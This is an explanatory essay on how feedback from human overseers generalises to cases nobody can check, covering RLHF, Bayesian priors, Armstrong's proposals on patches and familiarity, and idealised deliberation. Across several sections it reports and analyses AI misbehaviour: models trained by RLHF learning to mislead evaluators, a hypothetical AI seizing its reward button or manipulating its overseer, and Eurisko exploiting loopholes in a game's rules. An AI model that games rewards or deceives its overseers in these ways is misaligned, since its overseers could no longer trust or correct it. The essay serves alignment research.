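# What counts as a correct judgment when an AI's overseer cannot deliberate long enough, and why feedback needs a prior to generalise

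## How AI systems learn from human judgments, and which cases the judgments do not reach

In training on human feedback, people judge an AI system's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train the system. Developers use these methods when they want a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the soundness of a plan. The system's overseer is the person whose judgments train or check it, working alone or with AI help. A label is a recorded judgment on a single case.

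These methods depend on the overseer judging well, but some cases need more thought than any person can give them, and others can never be checked. When nobody can check a judgment, it is unclear what would make it correct, and so which judgment training should aim for. It is also unclear what lets a system generalise from labelled cases to unlabelled ones, since many different rules agree on the labelled cases but disagree on the rest.

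### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard way to train language models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people first write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The model then produces two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better one, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

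In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One AI system answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and that preference is the label. The label does not show whether the person chose it for the name, the caution or the extra length.

Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, typically a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties scores to choices like this:

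$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities the same.

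The reward model then scores answers in place of a person. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes this to cost, since people supply a limited number of comparisons and the reward model scores everything after that. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, and developers subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts far from the version that imitated human writing. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained to score well may otherwise exploit its flaws.

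This procedure fits the reward model to the choices people made, whether or not those choices were correct. If people err in a consistent way, the best-fitting reward model will reproduce the error. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and evaluators who mistook this for a grasp approved it, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. A second camera might have fixed this, but Lang and Forré also list obstacles that a better view would not remove. A person may read every line of an attempted proof and lack the competence to tell whether it is correct, or understand an outcome completely and still be unable to put a number on how much they value it.

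Time pressure has a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were right. RLHF made the model no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on programming problems. Some of those people would presumably have given a different label after an hour, but the training procedure can use only the label they gave.

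### Cases without a reliable label

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need so long to verify the text that a single label would be prohibitively expensive. Hiring the lawyers and waiting would still produce the label, so the obstacle is cost. A second AI system might reduce that cost by finding a flaw in a few lines, which a person could then judge quickly. Debate develops this idea by having two AI systems argue before a human judge. Amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, builds the judgment up from easier sub-questions.

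Overseers cannot get a label for a plan to protect a coastal city from flooding over the next sixty years, however much they spend. There is a fact about whether the plan works, and people in 2086 may well know it, but that is far too late to train today's AI systems. Other checks are too dangerous to run. The direct test of whether a powerful AI system would abuse real authority is to grant it that authority and watch, which nobody can do safely. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Overseers instead rely on forecasts, simulations and trials with weaker systems, but someone must judge how much weight to give each of these, and that judgment has no label either.

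Moral questions raise a different difficulty. An AI adviser might be asked whether a future with twice as many people, each living somewhat less well, would be better than one with fewer, happier people. Two people could agree on every fact about both futures, think for years, and still disagree, and there may be no procedure that would settle it between them. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* refers to ethical questions that "have escaped philosophical agreement for thousands of years". Long disagreement does not prove that there is no answer, and a philosopher who believes in moral facts would say that this question, like the flood plan, has a true answer that happens to be out of reach. But a developer needs some definition of the correct answer to train the adviser towards it. One common definition is idealised deliberation, which says that the correct judgment is the one a person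 would reach with unlimited time, full knowledge and no bias. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a version of this when it defines human values as whatever causes people to choose as they do, "suitably corrected by reflection".

A case without a reliable label seldom appears as a blank in the data. People asked about the flood plan will answer, perhaps confidently. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria is not enough to make labels unreliable. Hardly anyone could state precisely what makes a photograph show a bus, yet people label buses very well. Systematic flaws are harder to fix than random ones, because a larger panel averages out random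 mistakes but does not remove a mistake that its members share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. A panel of physicists asked to label theories of light in 1880 would have produced training data that was consistent but wrong.

### What the labels leave to the prior

Bayes' rule gives a precise way to say how much a set of labels can settle. It describes how evidence should change the weight a person gives to competing hypotheses. The prior, $P(H)$, is the weight on hypothesis $H$ before the data come in. The likelihood, $P(D \mid H)$, is the probability of the data $D$ if $H$ is true. The posterior, $P(H \mid D)$, is the weight afterwards:

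$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(D \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to one.

For instance, a gardener buys an unmarked packet of seeds from a shop where 80% of packets hold fresh seed and 20% hold old seed. Fresh seeds sprout 90% of the time and old seeds 50% of the time. The gardener plants one seed and it doesn't sprout. Prior times likelihood is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ for fresh seed and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ for old seed. The posterior probability that the packet holds old seed is therefore $0.10 / 0.18$, or about 56%, up from 20%.

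The gardener may also wonder whether the flowers will be red or white. If both colours sprout equally often, every count of sprouts is exactly as probable under "red" as under "white". The likelihoods cancel, so the gardener's belief about colour stays at its prior value however many seeds the gardener plants.

Labels from an overseer can have the same gap. Take two hypotheses about the rule behind a set of labels: $H_1$, that people approve the correct answer, and $H_2$, that people approve whatever looks correct after five minutes. On sums and short factual questions the two coincide, so labels from those cases have the same likelihood under both, and

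$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The hypotheses make different predictions about the contract and the flood plan, where there are no reliable labels to choose between them. If the data include some cases that fooled people, $H_2$ predicts those mistakes and $H_1$ does not, so more data of that kind pushes the posterior towards the wrong rule.

A neural network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to pick some rules over others that fit the data equally well, serves as an unwritten prior. "Prefer the right name", "prefer the cautious answer" and "prefer the longer answer" all fit the comparison about the South African president, and the network's design and training method help determine which of them it ends up closest to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites evidence of the third problem, in reward models that favour long answers over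 better ones, possibly because people reward informative answers, which tend to be long, and possibly because tired people use length as a shortcut themselves. Developers can change the inductive bias by changing the network's architecture, the training objective or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters), but according to the DeepMind paper, nobody yet has a good theory of how to do this in a way that guarantees the generalisation they want.

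### Random samples and shifted ones

Researchers can do most machine learning without worrying much about priors because they draw training and test cases at random from the same pool, which makes the cases independent and identically distributed (IID). If a model errs on 30 of 1,000 random test cases that it did not see in training, its error rate on the whole pool is very probably between 2% and 4%. This estimate holds regardless of which rule the model learned or why.

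That guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when the cases a model meets differ in kind from those it trained on. Human feedback builds in such a shift, because the cases that get reliable labels tend to be the ones people find easy enough to judge. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk by a former OpenAI researcher, describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and the team trained a critic model to point out flaws. The critic became much better at finding planted bugs, which the speaker thought unsurprising because the test bugs came from the same pool as the training bugs. The team then tested whether the critic helped people spot failures in programs that a model had got wrong by itself. Accuracy rose on average, but by too little to rule out chance, so it is unclear how much of the skill carried over.

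That team had test cases with known answers, but such cases aren't always available. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the usual shift from training to deployment, because developers can keep training on data from deployment. They are more worried about the gap between a "training proxy", such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and the "true task", such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers use the proxy because nobody can reliably judge performance on the true task, so they also can't reliably measure whether skill at the proxy transfers.

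### Work that overseers no longer check in full

AI companies already face cases every day that take a lot of human time to judge. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if reviewers cannot keep pace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume will overwhelm oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts could understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Agents that act for long stretches add to the load. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval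 of every action as impossible and recommends human decisions at chosen points instead.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive model behaviour and unsafe plans by AI agents. Panels of three people working without AI help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The researchers also showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop. The result is still a problem for attempts to repair human judgment with AI advice, because the panels did worst where a correction was most needed. Shi and colleagues could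 count these errors only because they had chosen items with trustworthy reference answers.

Developers also hope to have AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. That research includes judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts disagree on such judgments, and no early test can confirm them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents trained on human approval to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

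## Stuart Armstrong's proposal to extend corrections to unfamiliar cases, and the objection to it

Overseers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, and the system might learn from those corrections to avoid mistakes that nobody would catch. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explored this idea in a short post from February 2017, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In its main example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. The owner adds a rule, or patch, against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase, so the owner adds a patch for blue vases, and later adds patches for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel.

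The robot keeps breaking vases because it picks whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Any behaviour it tries probably scores well, and similar ones probably do too. A patch that forbids only the first behaviour therefore pushes the robot to a similar one that may be just as harmful. Armstrong calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem.

A comment under the post describes a real case from the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from battle to carry fuel. Eurisko's designs used warships for this, so that a damaged ship at the front could swap places with a fresh one at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow these swaps. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself so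 that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

### From a list of patches to a general rule

Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer what they have in common. Even the first patch takes some inference, since it has to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light. Going from there to "don't break vases" looks like a small step.

He then gave a harder list: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, and don't obey a person who is drunk. Could an AI system infer from these that it should not imprison small children, when nothing on the list mentions children or freedom? Armstrong asked whether any set of patches could be rich enough to imply most of the others, and whether an AI system could learn from such a set without simply learning to manipulate the human.

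The patches can lead to manipulation because each one records something that a person objected to. The list of patches is consistent with the rule "don't damage what people care about", but also with "don't do things that make the owner object". A robot that follows the second rule can hide the broken vase or talk the owner out of caring about vases.

One commenter was hopeful about the vases, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so a network is more likely to learn the rule that the owner wants. Another commenter replied that this argument fails whenever the unwanted rule is the simpler one. For example, if people give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" may be the simplest rule that fits the data.

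A common way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to give each rule a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the rule's length in bits. If "approved by the overseer" is 10 bits shorter than "correct", it starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much weight. Ten bits is a small difference, roughly the information in two letters of the alphabet.

A third commenter thought the patches unrealistically narrow, because a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase does not conclude that breaking the blue ones is allowed. That is true, but the child already knows a lot about grandfathers and property, and this knowledge serves as a prior. Today's language models have picked up much of the same knowledge from text and would also extend the rule to the blue vases. It is less clear that they will always act on the intended rule when they can work it out. A reader commenting on *Value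 generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* argues that generalising a skill is different from generalising a value, even if the two are strongly correlated in current models.

Armstrong later commented on the 2017 post that he no longer really agreed with it. The discussion it prompted is still useful because it starts with vases and goes on to the cases that no overseer can judge.

### A score for how familiar a case is

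In that discussion, a commenter argued that an AI system will learn the approval rule by default. Suppose people mark some rewards as legitimate, because the system earned them by doing its task, and others as illegitimate, because it tricked or pressured someone. The natural generalisation is that a reward is legitimate if and only if a human would label it legitimate. The commenter thought developers would need to add something extra to get any other generalisation.

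Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to extend human corrections to unfamiliar cases, though he did not expect it to work as stated. Each situation gets a familiarity score $F$, which measures how close it is to a situation that people understand fully and quickly. Where $F$ is high, as when a robot puts a strawberry on a plate in plain view, the learner treats human feedback as accurate. Where $F$ is medium, the data include cases in which people gave a verdict and then, after careful thought, decided it was wrong. Where $F$ is low, the learner assumes that some of the feedback is wrong in ways that even careful thought would not reveal. It tries to locate those errors by extending the pattern it found at medium $F$. Armstrong argued that such a system would not simply settle on human approval, because it assumes from the start that human approval is sometimes wrong.

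The proposal relies on an analogy. At medium $F$, people check their quick judgments slowly, which gives the learner examples of the errors in quick judgments. At low $F$, it has to infer the errors in slow judgments without any examples. Suppose the verdicts people overturned at medium $F$ were all about answers that were both long and persuasive. The learner might infer that people are too easily impressed by persuasive answers, or that they lose concentration in long ones. If people at low $F$ then approve a short, persuasive proposal and a long, dull one, the corrections do not determine which approval the learner should distrust.

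The commenter replied that the scheme needs a good prior over correct judgments, and that this prior, after updating on the data, has to generalise correctly to cases where people cannot give feedback even in principle. The commenter added that it isn't clear what "correct judgments" means, since you can't put a human in a box and have them think for 500 years.

These difficulties are separate, because somebody could have a clear definition of the correct judgment and still have no data on the hard cases. Without a definition, it is also hard to say which hypotheses the prior covers. "The AI adviser's answer about population size is correct" only becomes a hypothesis once somebody has said what would make it true. The lack of a definition hardly matters at medium $F$, because a few more days of thought can substitute for one. The 500 years represent cases where no amount of thought that a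 person could actually do would be enough.

*What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, another post from the same circle of researchers, helps show how serious the gap is in different cases. It discusses how people could test a component that they have to learn from data, such as a program that predicts what a person would say. If the program predicts answers that people give after thinking briefly, testing is easy, because developers can put a question to a real person when two candidate programs disagree. Being able to check any question, without checking them all, is enough to choose a program nearly as good as the best one available.

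An AI system might rely on predictions of what people would say after ten weeks of thought, when people can test such predictions for two weeks at most. Nobody can check the ten-week predictions, but they resemble the ones people can check, so there is some reason to hope that a good two-week predictor is also a good ten-week predictor. The post expresses caution about relying on this resemblance, and more pessimism about cases that lack it. For example, a system might have a concept of a paperclip that predicts photographs of paperclips very well. Developers could compare those predictions with real photographs, but they would learn little from this about whether the system's plans for making paperclips with new technology would produce actual paperclips.

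Armstrong's low-$F$ cases include both kinds. The contract of several thousand pages is a longer version of the contracts lawyers check every week, so corrections to short contracts may well carry over to it. They seem much less likely to carry over to a question about how many people should exist.

The familiarity score also has to come from somewhere, and if people supply it, they may be wrong about how well they understand a case. The physicists of 1880 would presumably have given the aether a high score. A manipulative answer could also raise the score by making the person feel that everything is clear, and the learner would then give the most weight to feedback that manipulation had made unreliable.

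### A thousand labels and three rules

Under Bayes' rule, the labelled data in Armstrong's scheme cannot favour one rule over another when both predict the same labels. If the rules "correct" and "approved by the overseer" agree on 1,000 labelled cases, prior odds of 1 to 9 for "correct" against "approved by the overseer" stay at 1 to 9, and a million such labels would not change them. Prior odds of 9 to 1 would also stay the same, but the system would then probably generalise as its developers hoped. Its score on the labelled cases would be the same either way.

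Medium-$F$ corrections do have an effect, because they separate two kinds of approval. The 90% on "approved" might consist of 60% for "approved in haste" and 30% for "approved after careful thought". In cases where the overseer approved an answer quickly but rejected it after a day's work, "correct" and "approved after careful thought" might both give the rejection a probability of 0.95, while "approved in haste" gives it only 0.05.

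| Data so far | Correct | Approved after careful thought | Approved in haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1,000 ordinary labels | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| One correction added | 23.2% | 69.5% | 7.3% |
| Two corrections added | 24.9% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| Many corrections added | 25% | 75% | 0% |

Two corrections nearly rule out "approved by a hasty overseer". The weight on "correct" rises from 10% towards 25% as the hasty rule loses weight. Further corrections cannot push it past 25%, because the odds between "correct" and "approved after careful thought" stay at 1 to 3.

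Armstrong's assumption about low $F$ rules out the remaining rival, "approved after careful thought", because if careful approval is certainly wrong somewhere, that rule gets a prior of zero. But other rules besides "correct" remain. Suppose ten low-$F$ cases each have a yes-or-no answer. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to answer all ten, and the assumption rules out only the one that matches the careful verdict every time. If the learner gave the other 1,023 equal weight, it would rate each careful verdict as slightly more likely to be wrong than right, which is worse than trusting the overseer. To do better, it needs the prior that the commenter was asking for, which is roughly how often careful people err and on what sort of case.

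In later work on what he calls value extrapolation, Armstrong argued that a system does not have to act only on the rule with the most weight. Suppose that people show an AI system videos of happy people because they want it to preserve a world with happy people in it. The system might conclude that they want happy people, or that they want more videos. The second reading fits the training data better, but Armstrong hopes the system would still consider the first and pursue both goals. This would limit the damage from a bad prior, but only if the intended reading is among the system's hypotheses and has enough weight to affect what it does.

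### Known failures as negative examples

Armstrong answered the objection about priors by saying that people already know something about what failure looks like. They know, for example, that an AI system may push a goal to a bizarre extreme, or present an answer in a seductive way. He thought training should be able to use this knowledge somehow.

Armstrong's post on patches builds on an earlier post, *Emergency learning*, which describes what such training might look like. In its example, a person watches an AI system move a strawberry onto a plate and presses a button to reward it. A very capable system could get the reward more reliably by taking control of the button or the person. The post therefore proposes teaching the system what the reward should have been. Trainers would review rewards given by a drunk, distracted or hurried person and score each from −1 to 1, where 1 marks a fair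 reward, 0 a random one and −1 a reward that should count against the behaviour. They would also set up cases in which a weaker version of the system could get the reward by, for example, cutting the wire or playing a tape to convince the person that the room is haunted. The system would receive the reward in these cases, but the trainers would label them as failures. Descriptions of worse behaviour, such as threatening or killing the person, would provide more negative examples without anyone having to carry out the behaviour.

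A later commenter disputed the premise that a system trained with rewards necessarily aims at reward. If the commenter is right, the system is less likely to take over the button than the post assumes. The labels still do not determine what the system aims at instead, so the choice between rules remains open.

The post describes the nearest unblocked strategy problem as overfitting, in which a learner sticks too closely to its examples. A system that has seen enough photographs of cats can recognise a cat that looks like none of them, and perhaps it could recognise new kinds of bad behaviour in the same way. But if every cat in the photographs was black, it is hard to predict how the system will classify a white one. People can only give examples of failures they can imagine, so their examples may vary in only a few of the many ways behaviour can go wrong.

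The discussion of the familiarity score included a more exact version of the idea. Suppose a program $\tilde f$ correctly scores actions between 0 and 1, except for some vulnerabilities, which are bad actions that it scores 1 instead of 0. Suppose also that people can find vulnerabilities about as well as the AI system can. Developers then train a new reward function on two streams of data, one of the system's own actions $a$ with their scores $\tilde f(a)$, and one of the vulnerabilities that people found, each with a score of −1.

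The reason for −1 rather than 0 is that the same bad action can turn up in both streams. Let $p(a)$ be how often action $a$ appears among the system's own actions and $q(a)$ how often it appears among the failures that people supply. A learner that minimises squared error will give the action the average of its scores:

$$\hat f(a) = \frac{p(a)\,\tilde f(a) - q(a)}{p(a) + q(a)}$$

If people find a vulnerability exactly as often as the system does, the scores of 1 and −1 average to 0, which is correct. If the system finds it nine times as often, the bad action still gets a learned score of $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. A vulnerability that people never find keeps its score of 1. The method therefore depends on people keeping pace with the system they are training, which gets harder as the system improves. The commenter who proposed the method compared it to adversarial training, in which developers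 attack their own system and train it on the attacks that succeed, and said the method did not quite work as stated.

It also assumes that people can tell a vulnerability from a good action. If they wrongly put a good action in the second stream as often as the system produces it, that action's score also drops from 1 to 0. Sometimes they can be sure because they made the failure themselves. The people who planted bugs in ChatGPT's code for OpenAI's experiment knew each bug was there, even if they could not have found it in someone else's program. A person can likewise write a persuasive argument for a claim they know is false. But nobody can deliberately produce an error that would survive any amount of careful thought, because doing so would require knowing that it was an error.

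Features of failure that people can name in advance may help more than the examples do. *Emergency learning* suggests that a system is suspicious if it behaves differently with different overseers, or if it behaves the same way whatever its task, since it may then be manipulating the overseer and ignoring the task. The learner can apply these warnings to actions that resemble none of its examples. In effect, the warnings are part of a prior, written by hand. According to the post, this should work better for ruling out extreme actions than for guiding a system in strange circumstances. People have a fair idea of what an AI system not taking over the world looks like, but much less idea of what running the world well would involve.

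### Older puzzles about continuing a rule

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on how people learn concepts, gives an example of guessing a rule from labels. If 2, 14 and 8 are in and 3, 23 and 9 are out, most people guess "even numbers". "Numbers that end in 2, 4 or 8" fits just as well but leaves out 16. There are many such rules. If ten yes-or-no features describe each object, there are 1,024 possible objects and $2^{1024}$ ways to sort them into two groups, a number with 309 digits. Each label rules out half of the remaining rules, and exactly half of those still left put any given unlabelled object in. A learner that started with equal weight on every rule could therefore see labels for 1,023 objects and still give the last one a 50% chance of being in.

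The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in 1955 with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first dug up in 2031 will be blue, not green.

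Goodman pointed out that whether green seems the obvious choice over grue depends on which words a person starts with. The definition of grue has a date in it for someone who starts with "green", but someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would need a date to define green. The same is true of the preference for short rules, because a rule's length depends on the language used to write it. For example, "approved by the overseer" is a short rule for a learner that already has a detailed model of the overseer. Goodman's answer was that people project the words they have most often used in past predictions. Human habits of description then serve as a prior, and an AI system may not share them.

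Saul Kripke's puzzle, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is about what the person giving the examples means. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's past answers fit both rules. People can settle Goodman's question about emeralds by waiting until 2031 and looking, but Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about the person settles which rule they meant, so waiting would not help. The commenter's complaint about the missing prior is much like Goodman's problem, and the complaint about the unclear meaning of "correct judgments" is much like Kripke's. Researchers doing formal work on inferring preferences from behaviour have since proved that a similar ambiguity arises when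 nobody knows how the person errs.

One reply to the sceptic is that the person meant whichever rule matches the answers they would give if asked. Kripke objected that people make mistakes when adding, and that some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing the end of the question. Imagining someone who lives long enough and makes no mistakes doesn't help much, because we can't tell which answers are mistakes without already knowing which rule the person meant, and nobody can say what a human mind extended that far would answer.

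## A person given unlimited time to think, as a definition of the correct judgment

Kripke's objection also applies to idealised deliberation as a definition of the correct judgment, because it relies on an imagined person who thinks for longer and makes fewer mistakes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, define the correct answer as the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world and no time limit. Before the person answers, someone points out their biases in a way that helps them avoid those biases, rather than simply deleting them.

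Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium. The philosopher John Rawls made the term well known, using it for the state people reach when they adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. For example, a man might believe that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit when the money could have saved a child far away, and that distance makes no moral difference. He can't keep all three beliefs, but the definition of reflective equilibrium doesn't specify which to give up, and knowing more facts may not settle it either.

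### What direct answers lack

Irving and Askell give four reasons why a person's direct answer may be wrong. People have biases, including ethical ones such as favouring their own group, and a direct answer mostly reflects fast, intuitive thinking. People also lack knowledge. Whether an injury is medical malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more computation than a person can manage.

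The last reason is that the correct judgment may differ between communities. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the correct choice may be to return at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. Longer thought does little here, because a person who knew everything about two communities with different customs would still have to give a different answer for each.

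The definition is also of little use for purely factual questions. Whether the city floods determines whether an answer about the flood plan is correct, however long anyone thinks about it. Deliberation matters more for questions such as how many people should exist.

Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human is "a neoclassically rational entity" inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If people were like that, removing their biases would reveal what they really valued. Irving and Askell think moral judgment comes from a messy combination of brain areas, in which reasoning plays a limited role. A parent who would save their own child before two strangers may be showing a bias or a value, and the idealised answer depends on which it is.

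They also expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to remain no matter how much people reflect. They mostly discuss a single person's values, because they consider the problem hard enough even for one person.

### Defining the answer and approximating it

The AI researcher David Krueger described a more general version in an online discussion of debate, amplification and similar methods, in which AI assistants help a person judge. He started from a trusted decision process, meaning any way of making decisions that developers are willing to treat as authoritative, such as one human who deliberates for as long as they want. He thought this example was a reasonable starting point, though not a perfect target. Training should then produce an AI system that makes the same decisions much faster, perhaps in seconds where the trusted process would need billions of years.

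The discussion persuaded Krueger that it helps to separate the process that defines what people want from the method that approximates it. Someone could accept unlimited deliberation as the definition but doubt that debate would reproduce its results, or trust debate to reproduce them but fear that a person who thought for a billion years would go mad. HCH, an imagined tree of people who each think only briefly, was another candidate definition.

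Krueger worried mainly about the approximation. Developers can compare an AI system with the trusted process only on problems where the process finishes quickly, and must hope that the match continues on problems where the process would take billions of years. Another participant thought that no test could justify this hope if developers treat the process as a black box. On some questions, long deliberation may do something the AI system cannot copy, and a good test result shows only that the test did not include those questions. Developers therefore need a prior about how deliberation works.

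The same problem came up in a separate exchange about how long people will need to stay involved in overseeing AI. One researcher pointed out that a committee is a physical system, so an AI system that predicts physical systems well could predict the committee's verdict on a proposal without the committee having to meet. A researcher on the other side asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. As with the predictions of ten weeks' thought, people could check them only for meetings short enough to hold.

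Krueger explained his unease about AI assistance by imagining two copies of himself. Copy A makes a decision with help from AI assistants, copy B makes it alone, and they disagree. Krueger was more inclined to trust B, because the assistants might have influenced A badly. The panels that Shi and colleagues studied give this some support, since they did worse on the items where the AI's suggestions were wrong. But B is an unaided person with limited time, and developers want AI assistance because such people make mistakes. The disagreement does not show which copy is closer to the verdict both would reach after unlimited thought.

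Another participant doubted that anyone can yet fully separate the definition from the approximation. As Krueger understood the objection, unlimited deliberation is not properly defined until someone says what would count as manipulating it. Krueger replied that, for the sake of discussion, one could assume a tolerable account of manipulation exists. That is a large assumption, because a person who thinks for centuries will need books, conversation and new arguments, and whoever supplies them can influence the person's conclusions. If an AI system supplies them, the approximation becomes part of the definition.

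### A hidden function and a hidden state

One of Krueger's correspondents argued that some deliberation may be impossible to imitate. Suppose that a person's brain contains a function $H$ and a state $S$, and that the person cannot inspect either of them. In each period, $H$ takes the current state and an input $x$ and produces a new state and an output. The person can report the output, which then becomes the next input:

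$$(S_{t+1},\; x_{t+1}) = H(S_t,\; x_t)$$

The person's question is what the output will be after $n$ periods, which they can answer by going through all $n$. In the analogy, $H$ is philosophical deliberation, and $S$ is any information in the brain that affects the deliberation and changes during it, but that the person cannot describe.

A toy version shows why the hidden state matters. Let the state and the input each be a single digit. $H$ multiplies the state by 6 and adds the input. The tens digit of the result is the new state, and the units digit is the output. Two people both begin with the input 1, but one has a hidden state of 3 and the other 8.

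| Period | Output from starting state 3 | Output from starting state 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |

After one period the two people look identical. They agree again in the third period, but by then their hidden states are 1 and 2, so they give different answers in the fourth.

A learner could work out this toy rule from enough examples. The argument in the discussion therefore uses a cryptographic hash function for $H$, so even a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated output. An AI model trained on the person's answers would have no pattern to learn. Splitting the work among assistants would not help either, because the fiftieth period starts from the state that the forty-ninth left, and the person cannot write that state down and hand it to anyone.

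Krueger first took this as a technical version of a familiar point, that some problems cannot be split into parts for assistants to work on at the same time. The other participant thought the argument might hold even if the assistants had unlimited time. Krueger disagreed, because the human in charge can always ignore the assistants and decide alone. He is right if the human remains in charge and has unlimited time, since the human can then run $H$ for all $n$ periods. But this saves no time. Developers want a trained system that can replace the human, and such a system would have to learn $H$.

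Human thought is surely easier to learn than a hash function, since people can explain many of their reasons and friends often predict each other's opinions. But small errors could still add up over a long deliberation. If a model imitates each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

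Those errors matter less if deliberation tends to reach the same conclusion from many starting points, because later steps can then correct earlier ones. If it does not, the definition itself has a problem, because someone who started in a slightly different mood might reach a completely different verdict, and it would be hard to say why either verdict was correct.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

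Unlimited deliberation might lead to a single result even if nobody can ever observe it, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether it would.

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral statements describe how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise like a normal person. On this view, one act is better than another if such an observer would prefer it.

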